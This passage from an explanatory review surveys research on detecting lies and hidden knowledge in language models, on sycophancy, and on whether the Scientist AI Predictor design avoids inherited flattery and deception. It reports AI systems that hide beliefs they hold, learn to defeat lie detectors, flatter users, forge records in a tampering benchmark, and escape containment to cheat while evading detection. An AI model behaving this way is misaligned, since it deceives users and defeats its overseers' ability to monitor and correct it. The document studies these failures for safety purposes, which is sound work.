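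Swapping the two numbers leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". The same reversal arose with three sources and no answer key. Burns and colleagues scored both directions against the correct answers and kept the better one.

The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions. The probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, averaged over five of the models (the sixth had trained on most of the questions). The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. Most of the other models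 weren't misled, so this evidence comes from a single model.

### What the probe found instead

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied the method to simple statements and their negations, using a model with 33 billion parameters. The probes reached a very low loss but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate, and 50 is the lowest possible score when each probe is read in whichever direction gives the higher accuracy. Usually the probe had only learned which sentences contained a negation. Probes trained on labelled sentences also handled negation poorly. They classified about 82 per cent of scientific statements correctly, but at most about 40 per cent of the same statements when negated.

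Their more general objection is that consistency can't single out truth. "True and commonly believed" obeys the same rule, because:

P(true and commonly believed) + P(false or not commonly believed) = 1

Labels help only where someone can find sentences that are true but not commonly believed, and can be sure of labelling them correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that the probe's output isn't the model's degree of belief. Outputs of 0.6 for a sentence and 0.4 for its negation give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty however uncertain the model is.

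Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. A probe that gives "Yes" a 1 for odd-numbered wells and a 0 for even-numbered ones, and the reverse for "No", has a loss of zero. The proof doesn't establish that training would find such a probe, so they ran experiments, mainly with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla:

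- They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.
- They added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and not the review's.
- They described an Alice who always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On those texts, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave her answer, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods mostly gave the correct one.

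Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the second result, the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. That objection doesn't apply to the third result. Farquhar and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search usually gave the same answers as principal component analysis, which just finds the direction in which the data vary most, so the consistency rule apparently had little effect on them.

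In the plots, when Alice gave her opinion, the activations split mainly by what she thought, but each half also split by what the review said. This is encouraging because it shows that the model had represented both, even though the method found only the more prominent one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces this to a hidden assumption. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, and the method then relies on the assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

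Later work has focused more on which models and which kinds of statement a probe works on. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions the finding about negation, and suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. It trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on negated ones, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It counts anything better than chance as success, which is a low bar for a system that people would rely on. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three flawed assumptions in existing probes and propose a probe with more than two possible verdicts, which would suit well nine better than a forced choice between "true" and "false".

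### Models that answer as Alice or as Bob

In a better test, researchers control how a speaker's statements differ from the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The study produced 96 such models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions.

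They then trained probes only on Alice's prompts for the easiest quarter of the questions, and tested them on Bob's prompts for the hardest quarter. This imitates a case where people can check easy questions but need answers to hard ones from a model that is giving false answers. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

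The best probe scored 0.79. A probe that followed Bob scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. When it did not have to generalise from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89 per cent. The models therefore represented the correct answer while they were giving Bob's.

Probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched whatever the model was about to output. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the data, as its inventors intended. With more varied wording, it recovered nothing in the one model tested.

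In one set of questions, Bob mistook a region's largest city for its capital, as in taking Philadelphia for the capital of Pennsylvania. The models hardly learned to make this mistake, so there was almost no gap for a probe to recover.

The experiment shows that a network can keep the truth separate from a speaker's answer. But the base models had learned a great deal before anyone introduced Bob, and his name in the prompt always signaled his mistakes. With a popular misconception, nearly every speaker makes the same mistake, so a speaker's name does little to signal it.

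### Real and fake diamonds

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested a situation like the one at well twelve, where someone moved the sensor into a tank of clean water. They built four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to establish a fact. In a small trusted part, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted rest, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the fact is false. A method can learn from the measurements but never sees the truth in the untrusted part, and its score is the probability that it ranks a real success above a faked one.

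The simplest dataset consists of short Python programs based on the guarded vault. A robber may remove the diamond, and three checks measure the shine, the hardness and the printed contents of the vault. In one faked success, the robber takes the diamond, a hard rock passes the hardness check, and earlier lines of code have rewritten the other two checks to report a diamond. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which are fakes.

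One method trains a probe to recognize cases where the measurements disagree, on the theory that these are often failed attempts at tampering. It then applies the probe to cases where every measurement is positive. For well twelve, the probe would be trained on other wells where a sensor and a water-level log disagreed.

| Dataset | What the methods achieved |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
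| Stories about an AI system that has to earn a profit and may forge the bank's records | Looking for disagreement worked best but was far from perfect; some simple baselines ranked fakes above real successes |
| Texts edited according to a list of conditions | Looking for disagreement beat the baselines but stayed well below a probe trained on the truth |
| Functions that pass their tests but may be wrong | No method came close to a probe trained on the truth |

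Roger and colleagues contradict themselves on how close the four methods came to the best possible score on the diamonds dataset: the text is less favourable than the summary table. They call this dataset their least realistic. The methods did worst on the functions dataset, which is the closest to a practical problem. That may be partly due to the models, which weren't good at predicting the test results either. The last two datasets also lack cases in which a failed attempt leaves clear traces.

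### Knowledge a model has learned to hide

Other researchers train a model to hold a belief and deny it, then try to get the belief out. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) did this with models that assumed the user was a man or a woman. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that the model trained to believe the user was a woman still assumed a man 23 per cent of the time on new tasks. If a model has only learned to recite a denial, it has no hidden belief to find.

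The researchers built 13 models of their own that mentioned a secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one model used feminine endings because it took the user to be a woman. When asked the user's gender, it said it had no information about it.

They compared detection methods on these models and on ordinary models told to lie. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed:

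| Method | Models told to lie | Models trained to hide something |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on its replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured this method. Across 31 models, prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models, but nobody knows whether this holds for trained models.

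Activation oracles are more flexible than probes. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain another model's activations, so that a researcher can ask questions about those activations in words. In a March 2026 forum post, Neel Nanda and two colleagues called current oracles hard to use. Like the reporter in the vault example, oracles can be trained only on questions with known answers, so they could learn to give the explanations people would expect.

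Models can also learn to defeat such tools. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for reading out knowledge that a model won't state, and tests it on a model trained to evade it. The paper recommends using the method as one signal among several.

### Why the methods are hard to score

To score any of these methods, researchers need cases where they already know what the model believes. They usually use the rule in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

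Smith and colleagues give reasons to doubt such labels. A model may be role-playing, or the prompt may have changed what it believes. It may also mislead by reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without intending to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, has a view of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model trained to summarize loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring some nationalities and penalized for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. That could be a plan to fool the monitor or only a habit of phrasing, and we can't tell which from the model's answers.

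They consider several workarounds. One is to look only for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them, but that still requires knowing what the model believes. Another is to read the model's written reasoning, which is reliable for current models but may not be for future ones. They judge these workarounds useful but insufficient.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a model as believing something when it answers related questions consistently, and finds that larger models pass this check more often. A model could also consistently repeat a popular mistake. Cooney and colleagues argue that any stricter check is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. The test cases can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect in some setting.

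The quantity that researchers want to measure may change over time. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) cites work from February 2026 reporting that a model's internal representations can change dramatically during a conversation.

A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some of the three models he tested reliably misled people without stating anything false. A utility misleads people in the same way when it says its water "meets the legal limit" but knows the limit is out of date.

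### The same tests on a model trained on marked data

These results suggest that ordinary language models often represent both what is true and what a speaker thinks, and that it is hard to tell which of the two a reading reflects. Marked data would give each its own wording, so a user could query the Predictor for either without searching its activations. But training could still attach the factual wording to the wrong representation, so the Predictor needs the same kind of test.

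An artificial world would avoid part of the scoring problem, because its builders would know the state of every well and could calculate the ideal posterior. They could generate records from speakers with fixed habits, including a utility that calls any clear water safe. Factual records would cover only shallow wells, and the test questions would be about deep ones, as with Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones.

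The score should come from the wells where the utility is wrong. If the utility is right about 180 of 200 deep wells, a Predictor that copied it would be 90 per cent accurate overall but wrong about the other 20. Adding a random word such as "Banana" to half the records should not change the answers.

The builders could then give more and more speakers the utility's habit. At some point, the records will no longer contain enough evidence to recover the truth, and even the ideal posterior will favour the common mistake. A Predictor that goes wrong well before that point has a fault in its training.

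A probe would help locate the fault. If the Predictor's stated probabilities follow the utility but a probe on its middle layers, trained on the shallow wells, gets the deep ones right, then the network has learned the truth and the factual wording isn't eliciting it. If the probe also fails, the network may not have learned the truth, though the probe could be at fault.

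## Whether the method removes inherited flattery and deception

A Predictor could be right about every well and still be part of a product that tells residents what they want to hear. Flattery and deception get into language models in at least four ways, and the Scientist AI design deals with each one separately:

| How the habit gets in | Example | What the design does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people who flatter and lie | The model has read thousands of reassuring leaflets and writes another | Marks the leaflets as things people said |
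| Reward for answers people approve of | Residents rate "your water is fine" above a warning | Keeps the effects of an answer out of training |
| Deference to the user's own words | A resident says she is sure the water is safe, and the model agrees | Marks her remark as something she said |
| Deception that serves a goal | An AI agent hides a leak because reporting it would end its task | Bans the rewards that would teach the model goals |

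A flattering answer doesn't reveal where the habit came from, so most measurements cover several of these causes at once.

### Imitating people who flatter and lie

In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio lists imitation of people who wrote with goals of their own as one possible cause of recent misbehaviour by AI agents. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an early finding that fits this explanation. Perez and colleagues generated tests automatically and found that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Better imitation of conversations might well produce this behaviour, but so might learning to please raters.

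Comparing models with people gives a better idea of how much imitation can explain. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this for 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

| Prompts | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models, on average |
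|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 48% higher than people |
| 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a signature | – | 47% |

The charts label the 48 as a difference from the human rate, which would put the models at 87 per cent. If it is instead a relative increase, they were at about 58 per cent. Either way, a model that only imitated the people in the comparison would have endorsed users much less often. Imitation could still explain part of the excess if the models had learned to write like a particular sort of person, such as a salesman. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

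Contextualization deals with imitation by recording the flattery as an event. "The courtier told the king that his poem was superb" can go into the data as true, and the Explainer can propose that the courtier wanted a favour. The Predictor can then explain the praise without reference to the poem's quality. It still has to learn how courtiers talk to explain what they say. The method works only if the factual wording draws on something other than that knowledge, and the experiments in which models treated documents as true despite clear warnings suggest that labels alone won't ensure this.

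### Reward for answers that people approve of

Training on people's ratings can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters who see a flattering answer and an accurate one prefer the flattering one 60 per cent of the time. A standard way of learning scores from such comparisons gives the flattering answer a score that is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41, higher. Training then ideally changes the model's behaviour as follows:

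new odds of flattering = old odds × exp(difference in score ÷ β)

β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the model flattered half the time before training, it flatters about 98 per cent of the time afterwards.

Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer flattery. In three experiments, 2,405 participants either imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply about it, or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who received sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 25 to 62 per cent depending on the experiment, and were 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers two of the experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic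 replies about 9 per cent higher.

The experiments show that rewarding approval would favour flattery, but not how much of the flattery in the 11 models came from such rewards. Rewards can also discourage flattery. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a document that describes how OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and used a reward signal against sycophancy in later training.

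Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor because of what deploying its answers does, would do or ought to do. This rules out training on users' ratings and keeping whichever saved version of the network users liked best.

The rule even excludes rewarding the system for predictions that come true after it publishes them. If the system announced that residents would stop using well nine, they might stop because of the announcement, and training would then favour self-fulfilling predictions. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask the network questions of the form "if your published answer were q, how probable would the event be?", for several values of q. They describe getting accurate answers as an open problem.

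The designers can still use what happens after deployment, but only as data for a later training run. If a resident writes that she liked an answer, the next dataset can include her remark as something she said. The Predictor then learns what residents like, but nothing in its training rewards it for giving answers they like.

The July 2026 paper also states the rule mathematically, as a symmetry. Consider a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, with the published prediction influencing the direction. The prior is symmetric between up and down, so swapping the two everywhere should make no difference. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 requires an equal pull towards −5. It could hold the number at 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry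 only of the training process, since an untrained network will almost certainly lack it.

This version offers little protection against flattery, because it covers only futures that the prior treats as interchangeable. Futures with pleased users and futures with annoyed users aren't interchangeable under the prior, since past records contain a great deal about what pleases people. The protection therefore has to come from the plain rule, which outsiders can't easily verify. A company that trained five Predictors and kept the one its customers liked best would break the rule without any reward appearing in its code. Bengio and colleagues accept that the mathematical version is hard to certify from a system's behaviour and leave its exact relationship to the plain rule for future work.

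### Deference to what the user has just said

A model may also defer to a claim in the question. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues checked whether five AI assistants gave answers that matched the user's views, deferred to the user's factual claims or repeated the user's mistakes.

Sycophancy also depends on how users phrase their prompts. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments from the same year in which sycophancy was much higher when users made statements than when they asked questions, and higher still when they spoke in the first person. ELEPHANT, a test that Cheng also worked on, measures how far models validate users' desired self-image. According to *When the market asks no price*, models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48 per cent of cases. Their answers in those cases can't have reflected one consistent judgement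 about the dispute.

Some deference is reasonable, because a user may know something. Suppose a resident is 1.5 times as likely to say she is sure well nine is safe if it is safe than if it isn't. Her remark should then raise the probability that it is safe from 0.19 to 0.26. If the program around the Predictor instead put "the water from well nine is safe" into the context as a fact, the ideal answer would be 1. The protection depends on marking her words as her claim when she asks, and perfect training data can't make up for a mistake at that point.

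A user's question can contain a claim. When a resident asks, "Now that well nine is safe again, how much of its water can my baby drink?", the program has to extract the claim that the well is safe and attribute it to the resident. Otherwise the system would answer on the assumption that the water was safe. The rule about contextualizing imported documents therefore has to extend to the user's own message.

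The usual ways of measuring deference have weaknesses. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model "Are you sure about that?" doesn't distinguish flattery from a general lack of robustness, and that tests with an invented user identity may mistake personalization for sycophancy. Deference is easier to test in a system that states probabilities. If a second resident is equally informative and says she is sure the water is unsafe, the probability should fall from 0.19 to 0.14. A Predictor that gives these two residents 0.26 and 0.14 is using their remarks as evidence, while one that gives them 0.90 and 0.05 is telling each what she already believes.

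### Deception that serves a goal

A model can also mislead because doing so helps it complete a task. According to Bengio, trial-and-error training produces systems that behave as if they were still seeking rewards, and these systems can deceive, flatter or withhold information from the people who rate them. He hypothesizes that this explains recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. He warns that such behaviour could become more severe as AI systems grow more capable, unless developers rethink their training methods.

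LawZero argues that banning reward from consequences removes the signal that would teach a Predictor to pursue outcomes, and that a Predictor would deceive by chance only through a very unlikely combination of errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous replies. If one Predictor in a hundred would wrongly approve any given reply, and the errors were independent, the share that would approve all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

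They add that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and flattery shows why independence might fail. Suppose one Predictor in a million habitually treated agreeable replies as safe, and so wrongly approved each dangerous reply with probability 0.9999. About one Predictor in 2.7 million would then approve all 10,000 dangerous replies. The risk depends on how common such habits are among Predictors with similar training scores, which nobody has measured.

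The guardrail checks each answer separately, so it can also miss harm that builds up over many answers. Suppose it blocks any reply that would raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 or more, and a chatbot sends ten replies that each raise them by 0.4. If the effects add up, the probability of harm rises from 0.001 to 0.05, though no reply is blocked. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem. They assume that the guarded system stays within an overall limit, and leave it to the builders of an actual system to show that it does.

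The theorem doesn't cover harm from isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors acting together. It also doesn't cover a single flattering answer to one resident, since that takes no coordination. The proposed test of the assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare is to train many networks from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the assumption, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

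### What happens when developers reframe bad examples

Some experiments have tested whether putting bad examples in a different context changes what a model learns from them. Tan and colleagues (2025) and Wichers and colleagues (2025) introduced one such technique in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and they leave it out when people use the model.

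Wichers and colleagues sketch a theory of why this works. Suppose a model flatters 20 per cent of the time, and the training examples flatter 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary training would raise the model's rate to 80 per cent. If the instruction "flatter the user" already makes the model flatter 70 per cent of the time, training with that instruction adds only ten points. If half of that increase remains when the instruction is removed, the model ends up flattering 25 per cent of the time. The useful lessons in the examples may also carry over only in part. If the same training raised accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent with the instruction present, and half of that gain remained, accuracy without the instruction would be only 70 per cent.

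In experiments by Tan and colleagues, models trained on insecure code with such an instruction very rarely showed the bad behaviour by default. But the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and prompts that only mentioned writing code, including "You write secure code", did so to some degree. The models had still learned the behaviour, but had tied it to a type of prompt.

The choice of instruction also matters. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction drew out the bad behaviour before training, the less of it remained afterwards. In tests reported in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), many instructions failed to draw it out at all, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. The researchers had to try ten rewordings of one instruction to find the best, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026)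 adds the instruction only to examples that mix good and bad behaviour, and gives the clean examples neutral, unrelated or opposite instructions.

Betley and colleagues found a similar effect of context in their 2025 work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained models on code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the misalignment disappeared when the same code came with an educational purpose. That is encouraging for contextualization, because only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed.

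Later studies make the result look less tidy:

- Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes. Where training on bad code has little effect, researchers can't learn much from reframing it.
- Dickson found that the educational version still made models significantly more misaligned than they had been before training. In the runs behind *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the ratings didn't separate the educational version from the insecure one at all.
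- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained 104 control models on harmless versions of the data. On average, their measured misalignment shifted by −0.023, so they barely changed. One model trained on secure code shifted by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Its prompts differed from those in the insecure-code run, so training on code in general may explain part of the shift.
- *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The second stage greatly reduced misaligned answers on standard tests. They still appeared, at a low rate, when a prompt resembled the original training data.

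In an ordinary chatbot, a bad habit that survives but appears only with certain prompts is a hidden defect. A Predictor is supposed to retain knowledge of how liars talk, so the same result would be acceptable if only questions about liars drew on that knowledge. It is worrying, then, that a prompt about secure code could bring out behaviour learned from insecure code. A factual question about well nine might likewise bring out the utility's reassurances if it resembled the utility's leaflets closely enough. All these experiments fine-tuned existing language models, so they are only indirect evidence about the Predictor.

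### How the habits could come back

Even a perfect Predictor will produce lies if someone asks for them. The correct answer to "What would the utility tell residents if well nine were contaminated?" is probably a leaflet that falsely reassures them. The Predictor can also recover the next-word probabilities of an ordinary language model, so somebody could build a chatbot by repeatedly asking it how a human author would continue. Fornasiere and colleagues note that generating text this way often produces goal-directed behaviour, because people have goals. Their ban on questions about what agents would do should block such requests, but it only restricts access, so anyone who got hold of the Predictor itself could ignore it.

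Mislabelled records could bring flattery back into the factual answers. Random mistakes would scatter false beliefs across many subjects, but systematic ones would be worse. If the marking program tended to treat official documents as measurements, the Predictor would learn to treat institutions' claims about themselves as true. Its answers would then favour the utility over the residents, and it would give them with full confidence.

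Flattery and deception may return most easily through the code around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues allow this code to call an untrusted AI agent and use the Predictor to check its proposals, and they acknowledge that the resulting system may itself be an agent. They require explicit, audited rules for choosing what to release. But residents will probably want sentences as well as probabilities, and a language model that turns "0.19" into a paragraph could make it sound like good news. If its developers had trained it on users' ratings, that training would have encouraged this, unlike the Predictor's training.

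Withholding answers can also be a form of flattery. Suppose the designers count severe distress as harm, and the guardrail estimates that telling a worried parent about contaminated water would make such distress more likely. The system might then return no prediction. The parent would hear bad news less often than good news, even though the system did not distort any probability it released. Bengio and colleagues say that their analysis assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate treatment.

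Nobody has yet shown that a full system trained this way is less sycophantic than an ordinary one. The July 2026 paper reports no experiments, so the expected improvement rests on the argument for each part of the design and on evidence from models trained differently.
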